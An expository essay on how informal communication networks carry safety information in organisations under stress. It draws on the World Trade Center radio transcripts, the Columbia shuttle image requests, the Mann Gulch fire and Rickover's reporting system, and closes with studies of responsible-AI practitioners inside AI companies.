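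### Who became hubs at the World Trade Center

On 11 September 2001, two hijacked aircraft hit the towers of the World Trade Center in New York. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey ran facilities at the site, as well as the region's airports, tunnels and a commuter railway. It released transcripts of its staff's recorded radio calls after the New York Times sued for them in 2003. *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) used the transcripts to reconstruct 17 networks, one for each radio channel.

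The transcripts begin just after the first impact, at 8:46 a.m. Those from inside the complex cover about an hour and a quarter, and the rest cover about three and a half hours. Nine channels belonged to what the researchers call specialists, mainly police and security staff trained for emergencies. The other eight belonged to people such as lift engineers, building mechanics, and airport and railway employees.

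Petrescu-Prahova and Butts worked out who spoke to whom in 15,830 transmissions, some of them partly inaudible. A second person checked a sample of 50 pairs of consecutive transmissions and agreed with 95 percent of the individual judgements. They left out calls to groups, such as "all units", because they didn't know who belonged to each group.

Much of the communication was about where people were. Building staff who had left the towers agreed to meet at a street corner. When they had to move, they chose another meeting place and told the colleagues who were still on their way out. On the Lincoln Tunnel channel, a central desk ordered that no traffic should enter New York. Another unit then called a third to check that it had received the order, so the central desk did not have to.

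In every network, a few people connected many others who had no direct contact with each other. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts counted as coordinators those who were in roughly the top tenth of their network for both degree and betweenness. They then checked whether each of these hubs held a formal coordinating role, such as dispatcher or desk operator. The totals for all 17 networks are:

| | Became hubs | Did not | Share who became hubs |
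|---|---|---|---|
| Formal coordinating role | 24 | 73 | 25% |
| No such role | 161 | 1,724 | 9% |

Only 24 of the 185 hubs, or 13 percent, held a formal coordinating role. People with such a role were almost three times as likely as others to become hubs, but three out of four of them did not. There were only 97 of them, so even if all had become hubs, nearly half of the hubs would still have been other people.

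Petrescu-Prahova and Butts had expected the specialists to rely more on formal roles. Among the specialists, 12 of 64 hubs held a formal role, compared with 12 of 121 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Radio Communication Networks in the World Trade Center Disaster* also reports that the two kinds of network were similar in most respects.

The 13 percent figure probably understates the role of formal positions. The researchers had no staff list, so they inferred formal roles from words such as "desk", "dispatch" or "command" in the names people used on the radio. They would have counted a foreman whom everybody called John as having no formal role, even if his job was to direct the others. They also had no recordings from an ordinary morning, so they could not check whether some of the 161 were already informal coordinators before the disaster.

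An older laboratory simulation of a police department under disaster conditions, which Petrescu-Prahova and Butts cite, did find a change of this kind. Sergeants, who were not normally central in handling cases, became central to the team, taking in information from all sources and passing it on to the others. The sergeants held a middle rank, but the radio transcripts do not show whether most hubs at the World Trade Center did too.

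The hubs were not necessarily the people who knew the most. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts suggest that people may have called whoever they had just heard on the air, or whoever was somewhere safe enough to answer. Renshaw, Livas and colleagues (2023) later modelled how the hubs formed, in *Modeling complex interactions in a disrupted environment*, and found that three tendencies mattered: continuing existing conversations, calling people who were already busy on the radio, and calling those with formal roles. Someone who happened to speak early could therefore attract more and more calls. This differs from an aircraft carrier, where officers deferred to a chief because they had watched him work. Nobody measured whether groups with better-placed hubs got more people out.

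If an organisation gives good radios, or priority on a crowded channel, only to people with formal coordinating roles, it may exclude most of the people who will do the coordinating.

### What a hedge fund's staff did when prices jumped

*Social Networks Under Stress* (Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg, 2016) includes data from ordinary days, which the World Trade Center researchers lacked. Its dataset contains every instant message that the staff of a large hedge fund sent or received in 2010 and 2011, about 22 million messages between 184 employees and some 8,500 outside contacts.

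For each share and each day, the researchers drew a network of the employees who had mentioned that share to one another, and compared it with the size of that day's price change. They looked at three features: clustering, which is the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other; the number of conversations between people who had exchanged the most messages in the past; and the proportion of ties that connected an employee to someone outside the firm.

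On days with large price movements, more people discussed the share, but the network became more closed. Clustering rose, staff relied more on their established contacts, and a smaller proportion of ties reached outside the firm. Romero and colleagues say the network "turtles up". They found the same changes during sudden shocks, which they defined as a price move of more than 5 percent after three days without one. Most features of the network returned to their average within one or two days.

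The dataset is so large that even a very small change is statistically significant. When the researchers compared each stock with itself on other days, a 5 percent price movement was associated with a drop of at most about half a percentage point in the proportion of ties to outsiders, so staff did not cut off outside contact.

It is also uncertain how much of this was a reaction to a threat. The network changed in much the same way whether prices rose or fell, even though a sharp rise is good news for a fund that owns the shares. The traders may have turned to regular contacts because they were in a hurry, and a regular contact answers faster and needs less explanation. The shape of the network was a better predictor than price movements of whether the fund traded at a good price that day, but this doesn't show whether closing up helped or hurt.

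### Does stress open or close a network?

The researchers in the three studies examined different things, so their findings may not conflict as much as they first appear to. The simulated organisations did better with ties that reached across units, and the rescuers in New York relied on people who linked many otherwise separate colleagues, while the traders turned to people they already knew.

| | Task | Timescale | Prior ties |
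|---|---|---|---|
| Krackhardt and Stern | Get units to work together | One simulation | Set by the researchers |
| Petrescu-Prahova and Butts | Evacuate, find colleagues, close roads | One to four hours | Unknown |
| Romero and colleagues | Decide what to buy or sell | One day, then back to normal | Known from earlier messages |

Only the hedge fund study compares the same people's communication under stress and in normal conditions. Krackhardt and Stern's experiment examines which ties help in a crisis, not which ones people turn to. The radio transcripts show the networks during the disaster but not before it, so we can't tell whether they changed. The direct evidence that stress closes a network slightly therefore comes from one firm, and none of the three studies directly shows that stress opens one.

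The task probably explains part of the difference. Someone trying to find twenty missing colleagues has to contact people she rarely talks to, because her close colleagues don't know where they are. A trader with minutes to react to a falling price mostly needs an opinion he trusts. Romero and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose jobs were under threat turned more to distant acquaintances, who are more likely to have heard of vacancies elsewhere. People under pressure seem to turn to close contacts when those contacts can help, and to more distant ones otherwise.

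The medium also affects the maps. Everyone on a radio channel can hear an order, so the person giving it doesn't have to call each of them, and the listeners don't have to pass it on. The transcripts don't record this listening, which mattered so much on the carriers. An instant message reaches only the people in the conversation, so somebody has to write again to tell anyone else. Some of the difference between a network with a few hubs and a tightly clustered one may come from the medium alone.

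Organisations may need ties between units to survive a crisis, but these findings don't show that they lose those ties under pressure. The ties that became less common at the hedge fund were with people outside the firm, not in other departments. Krackhardt and Stern studied friendships, which don't disappear because two people exchange fewer messages for a day. And if a safety problem builds up too slowly to cause a shock, people have to pass on the warning through their everyday contacts.

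### When everyone asks the same person

In a 2002 Harvard Business Review article, Rob Cross and Laurence Prusak used the term "central connectors" for the people most others turn to in an informal network. They warned that these people can become bottlenecks. A few hold back information for their own advantage, but others can't keep up with both their colleagues' questions and their own jobs.

In the worked example, if each of the 25 cross-team pairs has one message a day to exchange, Ana passes on 25 messages a day. If each team doubles to ten people, there are 100 such pairs and she passes on 100 messages a day, although she still has only two contacts and her own work is no lighter. A growing organisation can therefore overload a go-between without anyone noticing that her role has changed.

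Groups keep forming hubs because hubs are useful. In laboratory experiments that Alex Bavelas reported in 1950, groups that communicated through a central person organised themselves faster and made fewer errors than groups without one. According to a consultants' review that Petrescu-Prahova and Butts quote, the police in New York had no central point for collecting, correcting and passing on information, and commanders acted largely on what they could see for themselves.

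This advantage depends partly on the task. Research that Livas and colleagues review suggests that central groups do well when people can divide a job into parts, and worse when they have to negotiate with each other. In a new and uncertain situation, such as a safety warning that nobody yet understands, the people at the centre are the most likely to receive more information than they can handle.

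Overload also helps create informal coordinators. As radio traffic grows in a disaster, official dispatchers may be unable to answer every call, so others start passing on messages. The unit that checked the tunnel order for the central desk took on a small part of the desk's work this way. In a company the process may be harder to see, because a colleague who waits four days for an answer doesn't know how many other people are waiting.

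Managers at a bank that Krackhardt and Hanson studied ordered their branches to communicate more, hoping to improve customer service. Consultants then mapped 24 branches and found that those where people at all levels talked to each other in both directions were 70 percent more profitable than those where communication ran one way. The number of ties didn't distinguish the most profitable branches. Profitable branches may also have had more time to talk, so this doesn't prove that two-way conversation raised profits, but it is a reason to ask whether a central person answers questions as well as receiving them.

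### What happens if the central people disappear

Researchers usually test how much a network depends on someone by removing that person from the map and counting how many of the others can still reach each other. Livas and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Fitzhugh and Butts that did this with the World Trade Center networks. Removing people at random did little damage, but removing those with the most contacts broke the networks apart. Removing people with formal coordinating roles did less damage than removing those with the most contacts but more than removing people at random, mainly among the specialists.

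This method assumes that everyone else carries on as before. In the worked example, deleting Ana separates the teams for good, whereas real people would eventually notice the silence and call each other. Livas and colleagues tried to account for this. They kept the real calls from the first half of the morning, removed some of the people, and simulated the next 600 calls using the models of how people on each of the 17 channels chose whom to call. They removed between 5 and 50 percent of the people in each network, either at random or starting with the busiest, with those in formal roles, or with a combination of the two. Including runs without losses, they simulated 35,700 sequences of calls.

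The people who remained didn't know at first who had gone, so they kept calling those who were missing, which the researchers refer to as "calling the dead". When the busiest people disappeared, specialists wasted 31 percent of their calls this way and non-specialists 27 percent. The gap was wider when people in formal roles went first, with specialists wasting 23 percent and non-specialists 14 percent. Wasted calls declined over time in most networks, but some specialist groups kept making them for a long while.

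After the losses, the networks mostly became better connected, contrary to what the deleted maps suggest. A message from an average person could reach 22 percent of the survivors, compared with 11 percent of the others in the network when there were no losses. Of the people who had made no calls before the losses, about 80 percent became active afterwards, compared with 41 percent in the runs without losses. Livas and colleagues compare this to an experiment with ants in which inactive workers took over after researchers removed the most active ones.

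However, this result is partly due to the simulation's design. The computer generated 600 further calls whether or not the busiest callers were still there, so if they were gone, others had to make those calls. In a real disaster, people who have lost their coordinator might make fewer calls, or none. The specialists' difficulty may also be partly artificial, because nobody in the model could take over a dispatcher's role, whereas a police force would put another officer at the desk.

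Livas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the reorganised networks would have worked well. In their simulation, a call between two strangers counts as a connection even if neither knows anything useful. If the missing person was the only one who understood why a certain valve must stay closed, her colleagues could call each other and still not learn the reason. The simulation deals only with lost contact, not lost knowledge. To restore contact, the researchers suggest training people to notice when somebody has gone silent and to call someone else.

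The simulation also has no one leaving because a colleague has left. Krackhardt and Hanson became interested in informal networks at a bank where 80 percent of the tellers were leaving. The reasons tellers gave in interviews had less to do with the formal organisation than with certain people they trusted, and when those people left, many others followed.

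## When do informal channels fail, and what makes them more dependable?

A network can also fail when all its central people are still in their jobs. In January 2003, several people at NASA knew whom to phone about photographing a damaged space shuttle in orbit, and did so. The military began looking for suitable cameras, but NASA then withdrew the request.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

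The shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven crew members died.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from sources outside NASA. *Decision-making during the flight*, a section of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, reconstructs who asked whom for them.

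| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale called the military on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a military support office, but said he was only gathering information |
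| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack passed on word the next day that shuttle managers were not asking for outside help |

Hale comes closest to an informal coordinator. He had a Top Secret clearance and had learned how to request military images in an earlier job in mission control. But he called an officer who was not the designated contact, and he did so without asking Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight. He also asked Phil Engelauf, in mission operations, to have the proper officer submit an official request, and Engelauf started to arrange it.

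Austin then told Ham what he and Hale had done. According to the board, she asked four other managers, including Engelauf, whether there was a "requirement" for images. All four said they had not requested any and knew of no official request. At 8:30 a.m. on 22 January, less than 90 minutes after the request was made, NASA's liaison officer told the military that NASA no longer needed its help.

None of the four belonged to the team analysing the damage. Ham later told reporters that she had never received a formal request for images (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). The board's account is compatible with this, and criticises her for never asking the analysts whether the request was theirs.

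The analysts were easy to overlook because their team had no official standing. Under NASA's procedures they should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a manager in the shuttle programme responsible for them. Instead they became known as the Debris Assessment Team, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says was in "a kind of organizational limbo". The only guidance the programme gave them was a deadline. Because programme managers had taken little part in the team's work, Rocha sent its request through his own engineering directorate. Partly for that reason, the managers saw the request as an engineering preference rather than a mission need.

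A contractor's manager told Rocha's co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need" for them. When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the images it needed to work out how bad it was.

The engineers also mistook Ham's refusal for a final answer to their own request, when she had been reacting partly to Hale's calls. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed a colleague a printout, but he never sent it because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, from mission operations, offered to try another route. Rocha declined, thinking that the same managers would have to approve it. Conte and a colleague still raised his concern with a flight director, who consulted Engelauf and declared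 the matter closed.

The engineers had plenty of contacts, but every route led to the same few managers. The people passing the request along could not say whose request it was or what would happen if NASA refused it.

Personal contacts conveyed reassurance much more successfully. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer close to the shuttle managers, told them that any damage to the heat-resistant tiles would be a maintenance issue to deal with after landing. They regarded him as the expert on the whole heat shield, and nobody asked where his expertise ended. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam may have hit. Spaceflight Now quotes the board's summary, which lists "an informal chain of command" outside the organisation's rules among the causes of the accident.

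A better channel would not necessarily have saved the crew. On 24 January, the team concluded that its limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. So many engineers came to hear this that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, a manager summarised the findings for Ham's team without the charts, and nobody asked a technical question. Pictures might have changed the engineers' conclusion, but NASA would still have needed a way to repair the wing or rescue the crew.

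### An authority outside the programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Otherwise, a programme manager under pressure to launch might relax the requirements. The recommendation addresses the failure to obtain images quite directly, because someone outside the shuttle programme could have declared the images a requirement.

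NASA first gave this authority to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Each was responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for an engineering discipline. They did not report to programme managers or depend on them for funding, and they could take a disagreement about safety to headquarters. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the existing engineering organisations. NASA then relied less on particular individuals, but it had placed the authority in the part of the agency where Rocha's request had stalled. At least on paper, though, the engineers could now reach the administrator without going through the programme.

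People with access to senior leaders do not always use it. During Columbia's flight, NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the possible request for images and said he would defer to the shuttle managers. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that it had expected to find safety staff deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management, but found them silent. Rocha, too, already had a formal role, as the designated chief engineer for the heat shield.

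There is little evidence of how well the remedy worked. In *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven members of the group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues) warned that judging the recommendations one at a time might give too favourable an impression. The shuttle's 22 later missions without the loss of a crew are weak evidence of improvement. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three even with no improvement.

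NASA's report on Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had thruster failures and helium leaks on its first flight with astronauts in 2024, is more discouraging. When the report was published in February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, according to Scientific American. The Space Review quotes him saying that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of mistrust. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw many of the same problems that he and his colleagues had found in researching Columbia, where experts struggled to dissent and share bad news. A technical authority is evidently not enough to prevent this, though it may have helped other warnings get through that were never in the news.

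### The Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and the crew of an American radar plane was supposed to track all aircraft in it.

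Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, tried to explain the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). The written rules required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered, but the army's helicopters had become used to flying in earlier. The helicopter crews were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and transmitting the wrong identification code for the zone. The fighter pilots flew past to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones.

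According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the day's official flight schedule contained no detailed information about the helicopters, so a controller on the radar aircraft did not pass any on to the fighter pilots, who did not know that friendly helicopters were there.

Snook called the underlying process *practical drift*. Planners write rules for the most demanding situation, in which several units depend closely on each other. On most days the units hardly interact, and some of the rules get in the way. Each unit therefore adjusts its practice to suit its own work, and because nothing goes wrong, the adjustment becomes normal. When the units do eventually depend on each other, each follows its own habits and assumes that the others are following the written rules.

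In the practical drift over Iraq, people in each unit could behave sensibly by local standards without knowing that another unit's standards had changed. The normalisation of deviance at NASA was different because engineers and managers looked at the same damaged seals and agreed to accept them.

A serious problem with informal coordination is that an unwritten arrangement works only for the people who know about it. It may work so well for them that they stop thinking of it as an exception. A helicopter crew and an experienced controller may know that the army flies in early, but a fighter pilot on his first patrol knows only the written rules.

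Leveson, Allen and Storey explain the same shootdown differently. They attribute accidents to inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation, from the people doing the work upwards. On this view, drift in local practice is only part of the explanation, because somebody above the units should have been able to detect and correct it. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different priorities. Snook's suggests that units should learn how the others actually work, while Leveson and colleagues' also requires commanders to check whether their rules still match what people do.

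The usual remedy is to give all units the same procedures and have them train together. The procedures alone are unlikely to last, since units can drift away from them again. Joint training can help because people discover how their practices differ while a mistake is still harmless. For example, a fighter pilot who tried to call a helicopter during an exercise would soon discover that its crew was on another frequency.

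It's hard to say how much this has achieved. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), which compares the case with the 1994 shootdown Snook studied, the ship was coordinating air defence for a nearby aircraft carrier. This time both units belonged to the same service and had an official reason to coordinate. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* lists other cases, although none involving US military aircraft since the Cold War has killed as many people as the 1994 shootdown. The list doesn't show whether the risk has fallen, because it leaves out encounters in which people recognised each other in time.

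### Mann Gulch and the loss of every role

In August 1949, a crew of firefighters in Montana lost almost all their organisation within minutes, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia still had managers, colleagues and telephones. Most of the crew were smokejumpers, who parachute to remote fires. They were walking through Mann Gulch when the fire cut off their route and spread uphill behind them through dry grass.

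Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in front of them and told them to lie down with him in the area it had burned, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. Nobody joined him. Dodge survived in the ashes. Two others, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, stayed together and escaped over the ridge, but the other thirteen died.

Weick (1993) asked in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* why the crew had nothing to fall back on once the normal order broke down. Its members had hardly spoken to one another in three and a half hours, first because the plane was noisy and later because they were separated. They didn't know Dodge well enough to trust an order that seemed mad. They also expected a small fire that they could control by the next morning, and most of their experience was with such fires.

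Weick suggested that each member of a crew should be able to imagine everyone else's role. If the foreman disappears, or his order makes no sense, the others can then work out what he would do and take over parts of his job. Weick called this a "virtual role system". He and Karlene Roberts had described a similar attention to others' work on aircraft carriers, but a virtual role system has to keep working once the group is gone.

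He also thought that people need to trust each other's reports, report honestly themselves and take their own perceptions seriously. He cited linguists who had studied the cockpit conversations before two airliner crashes. The copilots had softened their suggestions, for example by phrasing them as questions. Captains were less likely to act on softened suggestions, so bad news can lose force even between two people sitting side by side.

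The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Weick relied heavily on Norman Maclean's book about the fire, which was written decades later. Weick thought a partner might matter more to a firefighter than an organisation does, but his example was one pair of survivors, and Dodge survived alone. By Weick's account, the burned area had barely enough room for Dodge to lie down in the ashes, so it's uncertain whether it could have saved the others.

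Firefighters can practise improvising. Weick describes a National Park Service crew at the Grand Canyon whose members could send themselves to a fire, while the Forest Service relied on dispatchers and fixed rules. The Forest Service admired the Park Service's freedom of movement, and the Park Service admired the force the Forest Service could assemble. Weick did not compare their accident records. Freedom to improvise can also make it harder for others to know where anyone is.

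The more systematic remedy is the incident command system, which Californian fire services developed in the 1970s and American emergency services now use widely. It defines roles such as commander, operations and planning separately from ordinary rank. Whoever arrives first can take command, then later brief somebody better qualified and hand over to them. If a commander is injured, others know which role is vacant and what it involves.

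The system makes people replaceable without making them trust their replacements. Trust doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2013, nineteen members of an established crew died together at Yarnell Hill in Arizona, although they knew each other much better than the men at Mann Gulch had.

### What a personal contact can't provide

A telephone call usually leaves no record of the request, so nobody has to record refusing it. Austin said he was only gathering information, perhaps to avoid overstepping his authority, but a military officer described his inquiry in an email as a request for photographs. An organisation that settles matters this way can't count how often people asked for something or how often they were right. Hospital nurses' workarounds concealed shortages for much the same reason.

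Informal channels also make it hard to tell who is responsible. During Columbia's flight, Mike Card, a safety manager at NASA headquarters, called two safety officials about possible military images. One said he had been told that the strike was within normal experience, and the other deferred to the shuttle managers. All three men knew of the question, and each could reasonably believe that somebody else was dealing with it. Schomburg's advice influenced the outcome, but he did not make the decision, and because he gave the advice in conversation, he did not have to defend it in writing.

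Personal networks exclude people, often unintentionally. Newcomers, contractors and staff at distant sites have had fewer chances to meet key people. Boeing's analysts on the Debris Assessment Team asked Schomburg why they were working so hard if the managers had already decided the damage was minor. He replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

*Key-person dependence* means that a function stops working if one particular person leaves or is absent. In a milder form, the function continues but gets worse, as happened with the analysis Boeing ran with its Crater software to estimate the damage to Columbia's tiles. Experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had always run or supervised this analysis. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston in January 2003, and Columbia's mission was the first without the California engineers' direct involvement.

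The engineer in Houston had formal training but had used Crater only twice before. He doubted that the model suited such a large piece of foam, which the board later estimated at 400 times the size of the pieces used to calibrate it. He did not consult his more experienced colleagues in California. They still worked for the company, so the knowledge had not been lost, but moving the task to Houston had removed the usual reason to talk to them.

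Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a one in five chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a particular contact is still there after three years is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. With two contacts who leave independently, the chance that at least one remains is about 0.76. Having a second contact helps less if the two tend to leave together, as the bank tellers in Krackhardt and Hanson's example did.

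A second contact costs little while both people are in post, but a manager trying to save money may see it as duplication. People may also prefer to ask the colleague they already know. An organisation can check for key-person dependence by asking what happens when that colleague goes on holiday. If questions wait for her return, the organisation depends on her, whatever its chart shows.

### Rickover's weekly letters

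Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than three decades, wanted news that his managers had not edited. Duncan (1990), in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, describes how he arranged to get it from shipyards, laboratories and the Shippingport nuclear power station. His channels were official but kept some qualities of a private conversation.

Around 1980 Rickover had seventeen field offices. The head of each wrote him a weekly letter, and assistants attached their own reports of problems they saw, such as poor work on a reactor. The head could not read an assistant's report until the assistant had signed it, and could not change a word. He could add a comment or cross out a paragraph he thought minor, but the crossed-out text had to remain legible. These rules kept the head from quietly softening a report but still let him say it was wrong.

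Field representatives also had to telephone on fixed days, even if they had nothing to say. Duncan's figures imply about ninety scheduled calls a week from representatives, contractors and others. In Washington, Rickover's staff sent him pink carbon copies of all their correspondence, including unfinished drafts. Section heads were not allowed to intercept these copies. Because everyone had to report regularly, a call to Rickover was not in itself an accusation. Rocha, by contrast, could have reached more senior managers only by bypassing the chain of command.

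Rickover also barred his representatives and their families from socialising with contractors, to stop the representatives from becoming too close to the people they watched. This protected their independence, but they probably missed news that people share only with friends. Some contractors called them "Rickover's spies", much as army officers had resented Montgomery's and Patton's observers.

The admiral's attention could have the same effect on the navy's own people. In *Rickover Recollections*, a retired captain says it was not unusual for a commanding officer to get a personal call if Rickover had questions or concerns. Another contributor remembers officers telling him never to volunteer information or answer more than he was asked.

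Even with so many reports, Rickover's office missed things. In one case, a site had a series of small problems, and everybody knew about some of them. An investigation found that the manager was failing to cope with the work. Neither the site's representatives nor the engineers in Washington had seen what the problems had in common, although the letters contained the facts.

Rickover gave his representatives much of the credit for Shippingport's good record. Some of his engineers thought he exaggerated and that the plant's design and construction mattered more. In about 25 years, the representative on duty in the control room had to shut the reactor down only twice. This could mean that constant supervision kept the operators careful, or that a well-designed plant rarely needed intervention. Commercial plants with the same general type of reactor ran without Rickover's representatives, but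 a fair comparison would have to allow for differences in design, training and operating rules. Duncan's history is also an officially authorised account.

The system's greatest weakness was its dependence on Rickover. He read the reports, took the calls and made the decisions, and had his mail brought to him in hospital. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, he got rid of any potential successor as soon as one emerged. The navy replaced him in 1982, when he was 82. The organisation still oversees the navy's reactors, perhaps because he had spent decades training people who knew how to run it.

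### Rotation and security champions

Rickover disapproved of the navy's habit of moving officers to new posts every few years, because he believed nobody could master nuclear technology in a single tour of duty. Chief petty officers on the carriers spread good practice by moving between ships, which seems to count against his view, but they stayed in one specialty. Rickover also rotated his own people in a similar way. His deputy had run four different technical sections, and most of his senior engineers had once been field representatives.

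Rotation seems most useful when people change units but keep working on the same subject. They bring their knowledge to the new unit and can still phone their former colleagues. Boeing moved the Crater analysis to Houston without the people who knew it best. Sending a California engineer to Houston for a few missions might have transferred both the knowledge and the contacts.

There is still no good measurement of how much job rotation improves safety. Krackhardt and Stern's simulation supports the value of friendships across units but didn't test rotation. Rotation also means that each newcomer has to learn local details and earn trust, and a manager who expects to leave in a year may postpone an awkward problem until then.

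Many software companies use a less disruptive arrangement. A *security champion* is a member of a development team who agrees to spend part of the working week on the team's security. The champion stays in touch with the company's security specialists and usually with champions in other teams. A colleague who isn't sure whether a flaw matters can ask the champion, who works nearby and knows the code, before deciding whether to open an official case.

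A champion has an assigned role, so she isn't strictly an informal coordinator. But she keeps her old job and working relationships, so she is less of an outsider than an inspector is. The best programmer may be the wrong choice if nobody likes admitting mistakes to him, as with Tom Harris, the technical expert whom few colleagues trusted.

Much of the evidence for champions comes from companies and consultants who promote them. BSIMM, an industry survey of software security programmes, has reported that firms with champions score higher than firms without them. But the survey counts having champions towards the score, so part of the difference comes from the scoring method. Firms that can spare developers' time for security can probably also afford better tools and more specialists. A more convincing study would introduce champions in some teams before others and compare how many serious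 flaws reached customers.

Appointing a security champion can create a new dependence on one person if the rest of the team decides that security is now her problem. A deputy helps, as does protected time for the role. If her manager still expects a full week's programming, the coordination becomes unpaid extra work.

### Does official recognition spoil a network?

Official recognition of an informal channel can make people more cautious about using it, as captains may have become when the army took over CompanyCommand. If a manager asks a well-connected engineer for monthly figures on the concerns colleagues bring her, they may soon bring her fewer. They talked to her because their conversations didn't automatically become reports.

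But the engineers' calls about Columbia show how much a network can lose by staying unofficial. After the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer asked the military to make sure that future requests came through "official channels", so that unchecked ones would not alarm people. This was reasonable, since NASA didn't want its staff ordering military photographs on their own authority. But it also meant that NASA corrected Hale's procedure before anyone had properly considered whether his request was justified.

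An organisation can recognise some parts of an informal exchange without taking over the rest. It can give people time to visit other units and promise them direct access to a senior person. It can leave their first conversations private, so that someone can describe a vague worry without starting an investigation. But once a person asks for a decision, the organisation needs a written record of who is asking and why, and somebody has to answer the request.

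The boundary won't always be clear. A private remark about an immediate danger may have to become a report whether or not the speaker agrees, and people should know this before they speak. Requiring a written answer to every request also creates work, and a busy manager might respond by discouraging requests. Still, a short record would have helped in January 2003. If Ham had needed to send her refusal to the people who wanted the pictures, she would first have had to find out who they were.

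## Who carries safety information inside AI developers?

Much of what researchers know about how people in AI companies raise problems comes from studies of *responsible AI*, the work of keeping AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do this work. According to the review, the field once depended on individual enthusiasts and now has more official posts, though its members still do much work outside their job descriptions.

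Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. So nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own jobs, and the Berkeley group had found interviews of little use on aircraft carriers. In an interview, people may be more likely to recall advice the company ignored than news they passed on in a corridor.

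### From volunteers to official posts

In the earlier studies, people often checked an AI system for bias only because one of them had taken an interest. Some developers found a bias by accident, and some checks began as an informal chat at work.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee said that raising a concern tended to prompt the question "Whose job is this?" In several cases, the organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release.

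One interviewee took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to key people in the company to win support. This is a fairly effective form of informal coordination. When people forward a screenshot, the evidence stays attached to the warning, unlike with the telephoned requests for photographs of Columbia, although any recipient can still ignore it.

The figure of 11 in 26 doesn't show how common such volunteers were, because Rakova and colleagues looked for people who already did this work, partly by asking interviewees to recommend others. The sample would not have included employees who noticed a problem and told nobody.

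Since about 2023, studies have described software engineers, designers and policy analysts whose official job is responsible AI. At some companies, keeping records of how a model was built and tested now counts towards an employee's performance targets. But Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development. The new teams are often short-staffed and their members' jobs are often insecure, so people still take on work beyond their formal roles and some burn out. Even where record-keeping has become routine, it can be unclear who is responsible for it.

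The shift towards official posts is probably real, but these studies can't measure it well because most of them asked different people. As companies create such posts, researchers also find it easier to recruit people who hold them. Vaast, one researcher in the review, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics was seen as more important than before, but that doesn't show whether fewer warnings depended on volunteers.

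### How they get a hearing

Many of the people who carry safety information inside AI developers spend their time translating between colleagues. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops. Engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about its users but didn't know how to turn that knowledge into a test. One product manager therefore used regular team meetings to review the model's false positives and false negatives with both groups and ask what each kind of error would mean in use.

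A data scientist at another company had written a checklist for racial bias, which the company repeatedly refused to adopt. But every team there had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching a product. The data scientist made allies in the privacy team, and they added questions about fairness to the form. Because the form was mandatory, nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them.

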